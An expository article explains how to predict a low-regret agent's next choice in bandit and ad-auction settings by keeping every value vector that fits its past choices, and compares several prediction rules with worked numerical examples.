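# Predicting an agent's next choice from the value vectors consistent with its past actions

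## The problem: choices and costs are visible, values are not

Response prediction is the task of forecasting an agent's next choice from its earlier ones, when the observer knows the price of every option but not its value to the agent. It belongs to online learning, the part of computer science that studies sequences of decisions with feedback between them, and it draws heavily on the economics of consumer choice. One method is to keep every assignment of values that fits the agent's record so far and predict the option that is best under the largest share of them. Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2019) set out this method in *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* and proved a limit on its errors.

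The work was motivated by advertising auctions at Google, where all four authors worked. Google runs billions of these auctions a day and often changes the rules, for example by setting a new minimum price or changing how it estimates the likelihood that a user will click. Before a change goes live, the company wants to know how it will affect revenue and advertisers. Simulations replay the bids that advertisers made under the old rules, which assumes that nobody would bid differently under the new ones. Live experiments apply the new rules to a random sample of auctions, typically 1% or less, so they barely affect any single advertiser. If a change raises the price of a click by 10% in 1% of an advertiser's auctions, her average cost rises by about 0.1%, and she won't notice or respond. The company also can't easily give the new rules to some advertisers and the old rules to others, because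 advertisers from both groups often compete in the same auctions.

That leaves past behaviour as evidence. The platform knows what each advertiser bid and what it charged her, but not what she earned from a click, which depends on her sales and margins. *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (2019), a paper from Meta, starts from the same difficulty: logs often record what people did but not their private information or full reward functions, and people change what they do when the rules change.

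### One round of the game

Alaei and colleagues treat the advertiser as the player of a multi-armed bandit, the standard model of repeated choice under uncertainty, which takes its name from a gambler in front of a row of slot machines. The agent has k options, called arms. An arm might stand for a particular ad slot, or for a particular level of bid. Each round goes like this:

1. The cost of every arm in this round becomes public (c_i for arm i). Costs can change from round to round in any way at all.
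2. The observer, who has seen the costs and the agent's earlier choices, names an arm as the prediction.
3. The agent plays an arm and privately receives a reward, which comes at random from a distribution that belongs to that arm and never changes.
4. The observer learns which arm the agent played, and nothing about the reward.

The value of arm i, v_i, is its average reward, a number between 0 and 1. The value vector v = (v_1, ..., v_k) lists the values of all k arms. The agent's utility from arm i is its value minus its cost, v_i − c_i. The best arm in a round is the one with the highest utility at that round's costs.

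The agent doesn't know v at the start either. It has to learn from noisy rewards, and so it sometimes plays the wrong arm. Its regret in a round is the utility it loses by doing so, measured by the true average values and not by the luck of the draw. Suppose an advertiser can buy one of three positions on a page:

| Arm | Value (hidden) | Cost (public) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
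| Middle | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Bottom | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The middle position is best. If the advertiser buys the top one, her regret for the round is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10. If the observer predicted the bottom one, the observer's error, called the prediction regret, is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. Prediction regret is the utility, by the agent's true values, that an agent would lose by playing the predicted arm instead of the best one. Its sum over rounds measures how well the whole method performs. The observer can't compute it without knowing the agent's true values.

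Alaei and colleagues assume almost nothing about how the agent learns. They require only that its total regret over the first T rounds stays below a known limit f(T), called the regret budget, for every T. A budget of 20 over 1,000 rounds means that the agent gives up at most 0.02 per round on average, whatever algorithm or habit produces its choices. The question is how small the total prediction regret can be, given f(T), the number of arms and the number of rounds. Ordinary bandit algorithms don't help because they require the payoff of at least the arm they picked, and this observer sees no payoffs.

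The model only roughly matches real auctions in some respects. For example, advertisers usually learn the price of an ad after it has run, but Alaei and colleagues argue that recent prices are a good enough substitute.

### What a single choice gives away

Suppose the agent never errs. If it buys the top position at 0.50 when the middle one is available at 0.10, the top position must be worth at least 0.40 more to it. In general, playing arm a instead of arm i shows that v_a − v_i is at least c_a − c_i. This is only a lower bound on the difference between the two values. In the example, the agent would make the same choice whether the true difference was 0.41 or 0.90.

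Choices also don't show how high the values are overall. Adding 0.1 to all three values in the table raises every utility by 0.1, so the ranking stays the same whatever the costs. An advertiser with high margins everywhere can leave the same record as one with low margins everywhere. But because values and costs are in the same units, enough well-chosen cost changes can give a close estimate of the difference between two values.

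But the advertiser makes errors. In the round above, she bought the top position, and an observer who assumed she always chose optimally would conclude that the top is worth at least 0.40 more than the middle. The true gap is 0.30, and the difference of 0.10 is her regret in that round. Each inequality therefore needs some slack, and the regret budget limits the total slack across all rounds. The value vectors that satisfy the inequalities within that limit form the consistent set, which the predictor uses.

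If the costs in the table never changed, the middle position would be best in every round, by at least 0.10. An agent with a budget of 20 could then choose another position in at most 200 of 1,000 rounds, so an observer who always predicted the most frequent past choice would do well without considering the agent's values.

Changing costs break this rule. Suppose the advertiser buys the middle position for ninety rounds, and then its price rises from 0.10 to 0.40. The middle position's utility drops to 0.10, so the top position, with a utility of 0.30, is now the best. The frequency rule keeps predicting the middle and loses 0.20 a round until purchases of the top outnumber purchases of the middle. An observer who reasons about values can do better, but not immediately. The ninety purchases, again assuming the agent makes no mistakes, show that the top is worth at most 0.40 more than the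 middle. At the new prices, the top is the better choice if it is worth at least 0.10 more, so the old record doesn't settle which position is now better. One purchase of the top at the new prices settles this by showing that the difference in value is between 0.10 and 0.40.

### Why regret, and not the number of correct guesses

Alaei and colleagues give two cases against counting how often the prediction matches the choice, though that would seem the more natural measure. If two arms always have the same cost and the same value, the agent's choice between them is arbitrary, and no amount of data will help predict it. If an arm has so far cost too much for the agent to play, nobody can be expected to predict the first time the agent plays it.

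A wrong guess between identical arms adds no regret, which seems right. A wrong guess about a newly affordable arm may still add some, perhaps a lot, but each arm can be new only once, which limits how often this can happen.

Exact matches become a reasonable target when the best arm is always better than every other arm by a clear margin, for example at least 0.05 in every round. Each time the agent plays another arm, it uses up at least 0.05 of its budget, so with a budget of 20 it can do this at most 400 times. Each time the predictor names another arm, its own regret rises by at least 0.05, so a limit on prediction regret also limits how often this happens. Every mismatch involves at least one of these two events. Alaei and colleagues use this argument to turn their regret bound into a bound on wrong guesses, and it gets weaker as the margin shrinks. *Online Learning and Profit Maximization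 from Revealed Preferences* (Amin, Cummings and colleagues, 2015) does count exact mistakes, but it assumes that a consumer's values sit on a grid of fixed steps. Without a grid, two sets of values can be arbitrarily close and still lead to very different purchases.

Prediction regret compares the predicted arm with the best arm, not with the arm the agent actually played. If the agent makes a mistake, a predictor incurs regret for correctly predicting it, but none for naming the best arm. Prediction regret therefore measures how well the predictor chooses on the agent's behalf. For an agent with a small budget, this is close to forecasting, since such an agent mostly chooses well too.

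The advertising platform wanted to forecast revenue, and low prediction regret doesn't guarantee a good forecast. If the price of the top position in the table were lowered to 0.41, its utility would be 0.39, against 0.40 for the middle position. An observer who predicted the top position would have a prediction regret of only 0.01, but would overestimate what the advertiser will pay by a factor of four. Low prediction regret implies a good revenue forecast only when options that the agent finds nearly equal also bring in nearly equal revenue.

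### Recovering values, predicting choices, acting well

Such an observer might want to learn the agent's values, predict its next choice, or make decisions as good as the agent's own.

Recovering the values is the most ambitious goal, and observers do it best when they can run experiments. Zhang and Conitzer, in *Learning the Valuations of a k-demand Agent*, let the learner post the prices and narrow down each valuation by a form of binary search. In one of the two settings that Amin and colleagues study, a merchant likewise sets the prices and can learn the consumer's values for nearly all the goods with a number of price changes proportional to the number of goods. The exceptions are goods she likes so much that she buys them at any permitted price. Their values stay unknown, but no pricing decision depends on them. The observer in the 2019 model can't experiment, because it doesn't set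 the costs.

An observer does not always need to know an agent's exact values to predict its next choice. In *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012) consider a shopper with a fixed budget and linear utility, meaning that each good adds a constant amount of value per unit. She buys goods in order of value per dollar until the money runs out. To predict her basket, an observer only needs to know, for each pair of goods that she buys in different amounts, which one offers more value per dollar. If past purchases show that a unit of coffee is worth between two and five times as much to her as a unit of tea, and coffee costs one and a half times as much, she will buy coffee first whatever the exact ratio is. The same reasoning applies to the page positions, with differences instead of ratios. If the observer knows that the top position is worth between 0.10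 and 0.40 more than the middle one, any price gap outside that range is enough to tell which is better.

A learner can act as well as the agent without recovering its values or predicting its choices. *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization* (Bärmann, Martin and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner who watches an expert optimize a hidden linear objective. In one example, options have two attributes, the expert cares only about the second, and every option that comes up scores zero on the first. A learner who puts 99% of the weight on the first attribute and 1% on the second has the objective almost completely wrong, yet picks an optimal option every time. Even a learner with exactly the right objective may fail to reproduce the expert's choices, because several options can tie for best. The paper's general guarantee is that the learner's average shortfall, measured by the expert's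 true objective, goes to zero.

Later work on this problem, called online inverse linear optimization or contextual recommendation, has kept that standard. In *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021) consider a map service that recommends routes and then sees which route the driver preferred. That feedback gives no absolute estimate of any route's value, so they measure what a driver would lose by always following the recommendation. In *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026) describe a medical resident who learns by watching an attending physician pick treatments. They measure the resident's shortfall "in the expert's own currency", though the resident never finds out how large any mistake was. In the basic version of both problems, the expert always picks the best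 option, but the agent in the 2019 paper doesn't, which is the main reason its record is harder to interpret.

### Where the question came from

Economists have long tried to infer preferences from purchases, an approach called revealed preference, but for decades their central question was whether a record of purchases was consistent at all. Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, gave the classic answer. As Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) state it in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, a set of purchases fits some continuous, increasing utility function exactly when it contains no cycle of a certain kind. The simplest such cycle occurs when a shopper buys A when B is cheaper and, on another day, buys B when A is cheaper. Fitting past purchases is a weak test, however, because a flexible enough utility function can fit any consistent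 record without predicting the next purchase. Beigman and Vohra (2006), in *Learning from revealed preference*, showed that the class of all demand functions is too rich to learn from any finite sample, while some narrower classes are learnable. Zadimoghaddam and Roth then gave efficient methods for two narrow classes, one of them the linear utilities above, assuming that each day's prices and budget come from one fixed distribution. Amin and colleagues dropped that assumption and allowed any sequence of prices, even one chosen by an adversary, while still limiting the number of wrong predictions to the order of the square of the number of goods. All of these learning results assume that the consumer knows her own values and never errs. Alaei and colleagues dropped that assumption too, so their observer learns from a consumer who is still learning.

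## How past choices become a set of consistent value vectors

Before the agent has chosen anything, the observer knows only that every arm's value lies between 0 and 1. The value vectors that meet this condition fill a unit square if there are two arms, a unit cube if there are three, and a k-dimensional unit cube if there are k. Each choice the agent makes then lets the observer rule out some of these vectors.

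### Cuts from an agent that never errs

We assume for now that the agent always plays the best arm. If it plays arm a, then v_a − v_j is at least c_a − c_j for every other arm j, so a single choice yields k − 1 inequalities. Each inequality is a straight cut through the cube, and the observer discards the value vectors on one side of it. After any number of cuts, the remaining set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents.

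Suppose there are two arms, and the agent plays arm 1 when it costs 0.2 more than arm 2. Then v_1 − v_2 ≥ 0.2. With v_1 on the horizontal axis of the square and v_2 on the vertical one, the consistent vectors form a triangle with corners at (0.2, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.8). Its area is 0.8 × 0.8 / 2 = 0.32, so one choice has ruled out 68% of the square. If the agent later plays arm 2 when arm 1 costs 0.6 more, then v_1 − v_2 is also at most 0.6. This removes a triangle of area 0.08 and leaves a diagonal band of area 0.24.

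The band is diagonal because choices show only the difference between the two values, not how high they are overall. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) faces the same limit in a setting where a mediator uses payments to learn an agent's utilities. The mediator therefore aims to find only how far each action falls short of the best one. The edges of the square do give the observer a little information about levels, mainly when the values are far apart. For example, a difference of at least 0.9 is possible only if v_1 is at least 0.9 and v_2 is at most 0.1.

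Where the cuts fall depends on the costs. If costs never change, an agent that never errs always makes the same choice (ties aside), and the observer gets the same cuts each time. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a roughly similar situation in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. In the simplest version of their model, a learner picks repeatedly among actions with fixed rewards and no costs, and its total regret stays within a budget f(T). They prove that for any method of estimating the rewards, there is some learner for which the total estimation error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Yet an observer who names the learner's previous action each time loses at most 1 + f(T) in total. From such a record the observer can learn which action is best, but can't learn how far behind the others are unless the costs change.

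### Room for mistakes

If the agent makes even one mistake, exact inequalities rule out her true value vector. The advertiser in the previous section mistakenly bought the top position at 0.50 when the middle one cost 0.10, which seemed to show that the top was worth at least 0.40 more to her. If she then buys the middle position at the same prices, an observer who assumes she never errs must conclude that the top is also worth at most 0.40 more. The only vectors that fit both choices have a difference of exactly 0.40. They form a flat slice with no volume, which excludes the true vector because its difference is 0.30. If the top position had cost 0.49 in the second round, no vector would have fit both choices.

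Exact consistency causes similar trouble in games. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) try to recover every set of payoffs under which two players' observed behaviour is an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. In one of their examples, a player who always picks her second action fits any payoffs that make this action at least as good as her first. If she picks the first action even once in a million rounds, the two actions must be exactly equally good. A sample of ordinary size can't distinguish these two players, although the payoffs that fit them are very different, so no method can estimate the exact set reliably in every case. Letting each player fall short of the best reply by a small amount α makes the set change less abruptly, but a very small α requires much more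 data.

Alaei and colleagues also allow for shortfalls, but they limit the total over time. They give each past round ℓ a slack number r_ℓ, which is the size of the mistake that the agent may have made in that round. A value vector v belongs to the consistent set CV(t) if there are slack numbers that satisfy two conditions for every round ℓ before t:

- v_a − c_a ≥ v_i − c_i − r_ℓ for every arm i, where a is the arm the agent played in round ℓ and the costs are those of that round.
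- r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_ℓ ≤ f(ℓ), so the slack used up to that round stays within the regret budget.

A single slack number, r_ℓ, applies to all the comparisons in a round. It can't be negative, because the first condition reduces to r_ℓ ≥ 0 when i = a. An agent therefore can't build up extra slack for the second condition by choosing well for a while.

### Replaying the record under a candidate vector

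A vector v is in CV(t) exactly when the agent's cumulative regret, calculated as if v were its true value vector, did not exceed the budget in any round before t. This is equivalent to the definition because the smallest slack that satisfies the first condition in a round is the agent's regret under v, which is the utility of the best arm minus the utility of the arm the agent played. A larger slack would only use up more of the budget.

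The observer tests a candidate vector by replaying the record and keeping a running total. The table shows this test for the advertiser and three candidates, with positions listed in the order top, middle, bottom. Vector A is the true one.

| Round | Costs | Purchase | Regret if A = (0.80, 0.50, 0.30) | Regret if B = (0.90, 0.30, 0.30) | Regret if C = (0.60, 0.50, 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
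| 1 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.05 | Top | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.10, 0.05 | Middle | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.05 | Top | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Total | | | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Suppose the budget is 0.25 throughout. The observer drops C after the first round because its total of 0.30 already exceeds the budget. A and B both remain after all three rounds, although the mistake was buying the top position under A and buying the middle one under B. If the advertiser buys the middle position once more at the original prices, the total under B rises to 0.40 and the observer drops B.

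The slack numbers belong to the candidate, then, and aren't estimates of the mistakes the agent really made.

The consistent set always contains the true value vector if the agent's actual regret never exceeds the budget, since the regret replayed under the true vector is the agent's actual regret. This holds with certainty for any amount of data, because regret here depends on average values and not on the rewards the agent happened to draw.

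The set also never grows, because the total regret a vector implies must be within the budget at every past round, not just the latest one. Suppose the budget is f(ℓ) = 0.1√ℓ, and some vector implies a regret of 0.30 in the first round and none afterwards. The budget in round 1 is 0.10, so the observer drops the vector for good. If the observer tested only the latest total, the vector would re-enter the set at round 9, when the budget reaches 0.30. Early choices can therefore be quite informative about an agent that starts with a small budget. But if the budget is too small and the true vector drops out, it can't return either.

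Finally, the set is convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For example, the average of two consistent vectors is also consistent. In any round, the played arm's utility under the average vector equals the average of its utilities under the two originals. The best arm's utility under the average vector is at most the average of the two best utilities, because the originals may favour different arms. The regret under the average vector is therefore at most the average of the two regrets, so its running total also stays within the budget. The same argument works for any weighted average.

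The set is also still a polytope, with flat faces, and the slack numbers make its description much shorter. Without them, the observer would have to write a separate inequality for every possible sequence of better arms. For three arms and ten rounds, that makes 3^10 = 59,049 inequalities for the tenth round's budget alone. With slack numbers, all ten rounds need only 30 comparisons, 10 budget conditions, and the limits of 0 and 1 on each value.

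### How repetition wears the slack away

The earlier two-arm example shows how much a budget for mistakes weakens the evidence. The agent played arm 1 although it cost 0.2 more, so an observer who allowed for no mistakes could conclude that v_1 − v_2 ≥ 0.2. If the budget is 0.1, the agent might have used all of it on that one choice, so the observer can conclude only that v_1 − v_2 ≥ 0.1. The area of the triangle of consistent value vectors grows from 0.32 to 0.405.

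Now suppose the agent repeatedly plays arm 1 when it costs 0.5 more, and that 0.1 is the budget for all rounds together. If the true difference d is below 0.5, each of these choices is a mistake of size 0.5 − d. After n choices the total is n(0.5 − d), which can't exceed 0.1, so d is at least 0.5 − 0.1/n. This bound rises from 0.40 after one choice to 0.45 after two, 0.49 after ten and 0.499 after a hundred, because the same budget has to cover more mistakes.

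How quickly this happens depends on how the budget grows. The slack left after n such choices in a row is f(n)/n, the budget per round. If f(n) = 0.1√n, the bound after a hundred choices is 0.49 rather than 0.499. If f(n) = 0.1n, so that the agent may lose 0.1 in every round, the bound stays at 0.40 no matter how often the agent repeats the choice. Repetition therefore removes the slack completely only if the budget grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Theorists call an agent with such a budget "no-regret", which is slightly misleading because its total regret can still grow without limit.

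Rounds at other prices can slow this down. If f is constant, they affect the bound only if they use up some of the budget under the candidate in question. If f grows in every round, they raise the budget without adding evidence about these two arms, so it takes more repetitions to reach the same bound.

However, repetition cannot raise the bound above 0.5. To learn whether arm 1 is worth more than that, the observer has to see what the agent does when arm 1 is even more expensive.

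Contradictory choices can narrow the range of possible values and show how much of its regret budget the agent has used. Suppose the budget is still 0.1 and the agent plays arm 1 once when it costs 0.5 more and arm 2 once when arm 1 costs only 0.4 more. At least one of these choices must be a mistake. The two regrets add up to exactly 0.1 if arm 1 is worth between 0.4 and 0.5 more than arm 2, and to more than 0.1 otherwise. So the observer knows that the difference in value is in that range and that the agent has used its entire budget. The agent can make no more mistakes, so the observer can treat every later choice as optimal.

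Research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour in tasks with many steps, has produced similar sets. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines the set of goals that fit an expert whose shortfall lies in a known range, and a regret budget corresponds to a range that starts at zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators, each with its own limit on its shortfall, and keeps the goals that fit all of them. An extra demonstrator is sure to shrink that set if it tries something the others haven't and its limit is small enough relative to how much new behaviour it adds. The two-arm example follows the same pattern, with new prices in place of new behaviour.

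### When the regret level is unknown

All these sets require the observer to know a limit on the agent's errors in advance, which an ad platform usually doesn't. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that an analyst may be willing to assume that bidders have low regret but generally doesn't know how low. The solution is to treat the regret level as a second unknown, alongside the value. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, introduced this approach four years before Alaei and colleagues' work and applied it to advertisers on Bing. They define the rationalizable set as all pairs of a value and a regret level that fit the observed bids.

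Their advertiser has a single hidden value v, which is what a click is worth to her. Her utility is v times the number of clicks she gets, minus what she pays. The analyst knows the auction rules and the other bids, so for any alternative bid the analyst can work out how many clicks she would have got, and at what price, if she had made that bid throughout. Her regret is at most ε if no such fixed bid would have earned her more than ε extra:

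v × (extra clicks) − (extra payment) ≤ ε, for every alternative bid.

The analyst calculates the extra clicks and the extra payment from the data, so each alternative bid gives one linear inequality in the two unknowns v and ε. On a graph with v on the horizontal axis and ε on the vertical axis, the pairs that satisfy the inequality form a half-plane, the region on or above a straight line. The rationalizable set is the overlap of all the half-planes, so it is convex, like the consistent set.

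Suppose an advertiser varied her bid over a week. Per hundred auctions, a fixed higher bid would have brought her 5 more clicks for an extra $2.50, or $0.50 per extra click. A fixed lower bid would have brought her 4 fewer clicks and saved her $3.20, or $0.80 per lost click. The higher bid would have been better if a click is worth more than $0.50 to her, and the lower bid would have been better if it's worth less than $0.80. Every value meets at least one of these conditions, so she has some regret whatever a click is worth to her. This can happen to a bidder who bids high when clicks are expensive and low when they're cheap.

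The two inequalities are 5v − 2.50 ≤ ε and 3.20 − 4v ≤ ε, with ε in dollars per hundred auctions. Their boundary lines form a V. If her regret was $2.00, a click might be worth anything from $0.30 to $0.90. At $1.20, the range narrows to between $0.50 and $0.74. The lines cross at a value of about $0.63 and a regret of about $0.67, and no smaller regret fits the data. With more alternative bids, the V becomes a many-sided bowl. The lower boundary of the set still shows, for each possible value, the regret the advertiser would have had if that value were true. A horizontal line across the set at a known regret level marks the values that fit that level, much as CV(t) does for a known budget.

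The bottom of the V is the minimum-regret pair, the natural choice for an analyst who needs a single estimate. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2016) calculate the regret a player would have had at every whole-number value from 1 to 60, then pick the value with the lowest regret. This estimate assumes that the player's mistakes were as small as the record allows, but the true pair could be anywhere in the rationalizable set. In the example, an advertiser who values a click at $0.85 and whose mistakes cost her $1.75 would leave the same record as one who values it at $0.63 and whose mistakes cost her $0.67.

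Nekipelov and colleagues used a slightly different rule in their own data analysis. They minimized regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned, because a regret of $0.67 matters less for a large account than for a small one. Their rule tends to favour higher values than the plain minimum does, because the advertiser's utility rises with the value of a click, so the same regret is a smaller share of it.

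Conventional methods in economics assume that bidding has reached an equilibrium, in which each bidder's strategy is a best response to the others, and infer from a bid the one value that would justify it, rather than a set. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) draws rationalizable sets for nine frequent bid-changers in each of six markets, and notes that a regret-based method can't pinpoint values as the conventional methods do. Barbara and colleagues see an advantage in keeping the whole set, because the analyst can later choose a representative from it to suit the purpose and add further assumptions if they seem justified.

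If the analyst can calculate the outcome of every alternative bid in every auction, the set has no sampling error because, as Hartline points out, it describes what happened and isn't an estimate. In practice there may be too many auctions to replay, so the analyst may have to estimate the set from a random sample. Nekipelov and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions about how clicks and payments respond to bids, the error in the estimated set shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of auctions sampled. That is almost as fast as with an earlier equilibrium-based method for the same kind of auction, which relies on much stronger assumptions about the bidders.

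### One value or many, and regret against what

The rationalizable set and CV(t) differ in the number of unknown values as well as in the unknown regret level. Nekipelov and colleagues have one value to find, because a click is worth the same to the advertiser whichever bid wins it. Their set therefore has two dimensions, the click value and the regret level, and is easy to draw. Alaei and colleagues let every arm have its own, unrelated value. They point out that their model can represent the auction if each possible bid, rounded to a grid, becomes an arm. But an observer who treats fifty bids as fifty separate arms has fifty unknowns, and ignores that they all depend on the value of a click.

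The other difference is what counts as a mistake. Alaei and colleagues compare each choice with the best arm at that round's costs. This suits their 2019 model, where the agent sees the costs before choosing and can reasonably switch arms when they change. Nekipelov and colleagues compare the whole sequence of bids with the best single fixed bid. This suits their 2015 model, where the bidder commits to a bid without seeing that period's conditions, so she can't react to them.

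Comparing the agent's choices with a single fixed arm gives the observer less information than checking each choice separately. Suppose an agent with no regret chooses arm 2 over arm 1 twice, once when arm 1 costs 0.4 more and once when it costs 0.8 more. If each choice has to be right at that round's costs, arm 1 is worth at most 0.4 more than arm 2. If the agent only has to do as well as it would have done by playing arm 1 both times, arm 1 could be worth up to 0.6 more, the average of the two cost differences. At that value, the agent would lose 0.2 on the first choice and gain 0.2 on the second.

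Under the fixed comparison, good choices can offset bad ones. Total regret can even be negative if a bidder times her bids well enough to beat every fixed bid. Under the 2019 definition, total regret can't fall below zero, because nobody can beat the best arm in a given round.

Swap regret is a stricter standard than regret against the best fixed choice, but looser than a round-by-round comparison. For each arm, it checks whether some other arm would have done better across the rounds in which the agent played that arm. Hartline notes that low swap regret implies low regret against the best fixed choice, so a rationalizable set based on swap regret fits inside the one that Nekipelov and colleagues defined. For the same record and the same limit on total regret, the round-by-round comparison gives the smallest set of the three, provided the agent did respond to each round's costs.

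## How the predictor picks an arm from the set

At the start of a round, the observer has the consistent set CV(t) and has just seen the round's costs. Under each vector in the set, some arm has the highest value minus cost. If the same arm is highest under every vector, the observer predicts that arm. Usually the highest arm differs between vectors, so the observer needs a rule for choosing which arm to predict.

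### The volume vote

Alaei and colleagues choose the arm that is best in the largest part of the set. Each round, their predictor works as follows:

1. Read the cost c_i of every arm.
2. Form CV(t) from all the earlier costs and choices.
3. For each arm i, compute w_i, the share of CV(t), by volume, in which v_i − c_i is at least as high as v_j − c_j for every other arm j.
4. Predict the arm with the largest w_i.

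w_i is the chance that arm i is best for a vector drawn uniformly at random from the set. New costs move the boundaries between the arms' regions, but the set changes only after the agent has chosen.

In the earlier two-arm example, arm 1 cost 0.2 more than arm 2 when the agent made its first choice. At that point CV(t) was the whole unit square, and arm 1 was best only in the triangle where v_1 − v_2 is at least 0.2, which covers 32% of the square. The volume vote would therefore have predicted arm 2, but the agent played arm 1.

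Vectors under which two arms tie for best take up no volume, so the shares add up to 1. This assumes that CV(t) has some volume, which it does if the agent's regret always stays strictly below the budget, because the regret under vectors close enough to the true one then stays below the budget too. With a budget of zero, the set can be a flat slice with no volume, in which case the observer has to measure shares within the slice, for example by length instead of area.

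The volume vote resembles the classic halving algorithm from learning theory. That algorithm starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is right, and answers each yes-or-no question with the majority of those not yet refuted. Every wrong answer refutes at least half of the remaining hypotheses, so a learner with 1,000 hypotheses makes at most nine mistakes. Similarly, if the agent never errs, every wrong prediction by the volume vote eliminates at least half of the remaining volume. Only the vectors under which the played arm is best survive, and when the prediction is wrong, their share is at most one half because it is no larger than the predicted arm's share.

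The resemblance is limited in two ways. Repeated halving eventually exhausts a list of 1,000 hypotheses, but it never reduces a volume to zero, so there's no fixed limit on the number of wrong predictions. Also, when the agent has a regret budget, vectors that favoured the wrong arm can stay in the set, so a wrong prediction may remove less than half of it. Alaei and colleagues therefore needed a different argument to show that the vote's total regret is low.

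### Where the Bayesian reading stops

A Bayesian observer starts with a probability for every value vector, called the prior. After each choice, it multiplies this probability by the likelihood, which is the probability of that choice if the vector were the true one. Suppose the prior is uniform on the cube and the agent never errs. The likelihood is then 1 for vectors under which the played arm is best and 0 for the rest, so the updated distribution is uniform on the consistent set. In this case, w_i is the probability that arm i is best, and no other rule picks the best arm more often on average than the predictor's.

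This reading fails with a regret budget, because staying in the set can't be a likelihood. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and arm 1 costs 0.5 more than arm 2. A vector in which arm 1 is worth 0.45 more than arm 2 stays in the set whichever arm the agent plays, since its regret is at most 0.05 either way. As a likelihood, that would give each choice a probability of 1, when the two probabilities must add up to 1. A vector with a difference of 0.9 stays only if the agent plays arm 1. Someone who thought that an agent with a difference of 0.45 might choose either arm would therefore take a choice of arm 1 as evidence for 0.9 over 0.45, but the volume vote leaves the weights of both vectors unchanged.

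The vote also doesn't account for how much of the regret budget a vector has used. In the earlier test of three candidates for an advertiser's values, candidate A implied a total regret of 0.10 and candidate B 0.20. Both were within the budget of 0.25, so they count equally. If each extra 0.1 of regret made a record half as likely, A should count twice as much. But that weighting requires a theory of how the agent makes mistakes, and the mistakes of an agent that is still learning depend on its algorithm and its luck. With a regret budget, the observer doesn't need such a theory, but the resulting vote shares aren't really probabilities.

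The uniform weighting isn't neutral either. For two arms, a uniform distribution over the square makes differences near 0 much more common than differences near 1, because many pairs have similar values and only those near one corner have values far apart. A uniform distribution over the difference itself would give different shares and sometimes a different prediction.

### Four other rules

The centroid rule averages the vectors in the set and predicts the arm with the highest utility at that average. An arm's utility is its value minus its cost, so its average utility over the set equals its utility at the centroid. The rule therefore picks the arm with the lowest average loss, provided all vectors in the set count equally. Unlike the volume vote, it considers how large the loss from a wrong prediction would be.

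Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex set leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side, which is why Gollapudi and colleagues use the centroid in their route recommender. If the centroid rule predicts one arm and an agent that never errs plays another, the comparison between those two arms alone removes at least 37% of the set, however many arms there are. With ten arms, a cut that misses the centroid by 1% of the set's width is guaranteed to remove only about 15%, so any estimate of the centroid has to be quite accurate.

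The minimax-regret rule looks at the worst case. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes it for a system that must decide for a user and knows only that her utility function lies in some feasible set. An imagined adversary picks the utility function that makes the decision look worst, and the system takes the decision for which this worst loss is smallest. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) breaks the calculation into stages, which for the arms are:

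- The pairwise regret of predicting i when j might be better is the largest value of v_j − v_i in the consistent set, minus c_j − c_i.
- The maximum regret of i is its largest pairwise regret.
- The prediction is the arm with the smallest maximum regret.

The 2012 paper on games says that minimax regret is often infeasible to compute directly because the decisions and utilities are too complex. Here it is fairly easy, because the largest value of v_j − v_i over CV(t) can be found by solving a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve efficiently, and it doesn't depend on the new costs. For ten arms, the observer needs to solve 90 linear programs, and each new set of costs then requires only some subtractions. The method doesn't use a uniform distribution. Its disadvantage is that one extreme vector can decide the prediction, even if nearly all the others favor a different arm.

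*Contextual Inverse Optimization* (2021) also protects against the worst case, but with a single vector, the circumcenter, which minimizes the largest angle to any vector in the set. If that angle, α, is below 90 degrees, the worst-case regret from a fixed body of past data is at most sin α, on a scale where the worst possible result is 1. An angle of 30 degrees, for example, gives a bound of 0.5. For every α below 90 degrees, there is a set on which no other policy has lower worst-case regret.

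The observer can also draw one vector uniformly at random from the set and predict the arm that is best under it, which makes the prediction arm i with probability w_i. This protects the observer from an opponent who sets the costs. Suppose two new arms appear at the same cost, one worth 1 and the other 0. If the observer always breaks ties by taking the lower-numbered arm, an opponent who knows this can make that arm the worthless one every time, and the observer loses 1 each time. With a random draw, the observer loses 0.5 on average. If the shares w_i were true probabilities, a random draw would give the wrong arm at most twice as often as the volume vote.

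Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, randomizes more deliberately. His learner uses past evidence to score each available action against every other, then chooses probabilities such that no single action beats the random recommendation on average. Such probabilities always exist. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, each gets probability one third.

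The simplest option is to use any single consistent vector. Finding one requires only one linear program, and its predictions never contradict each other. But this method prevents few other problems, because the chosen vector may lie at the edge of the set.

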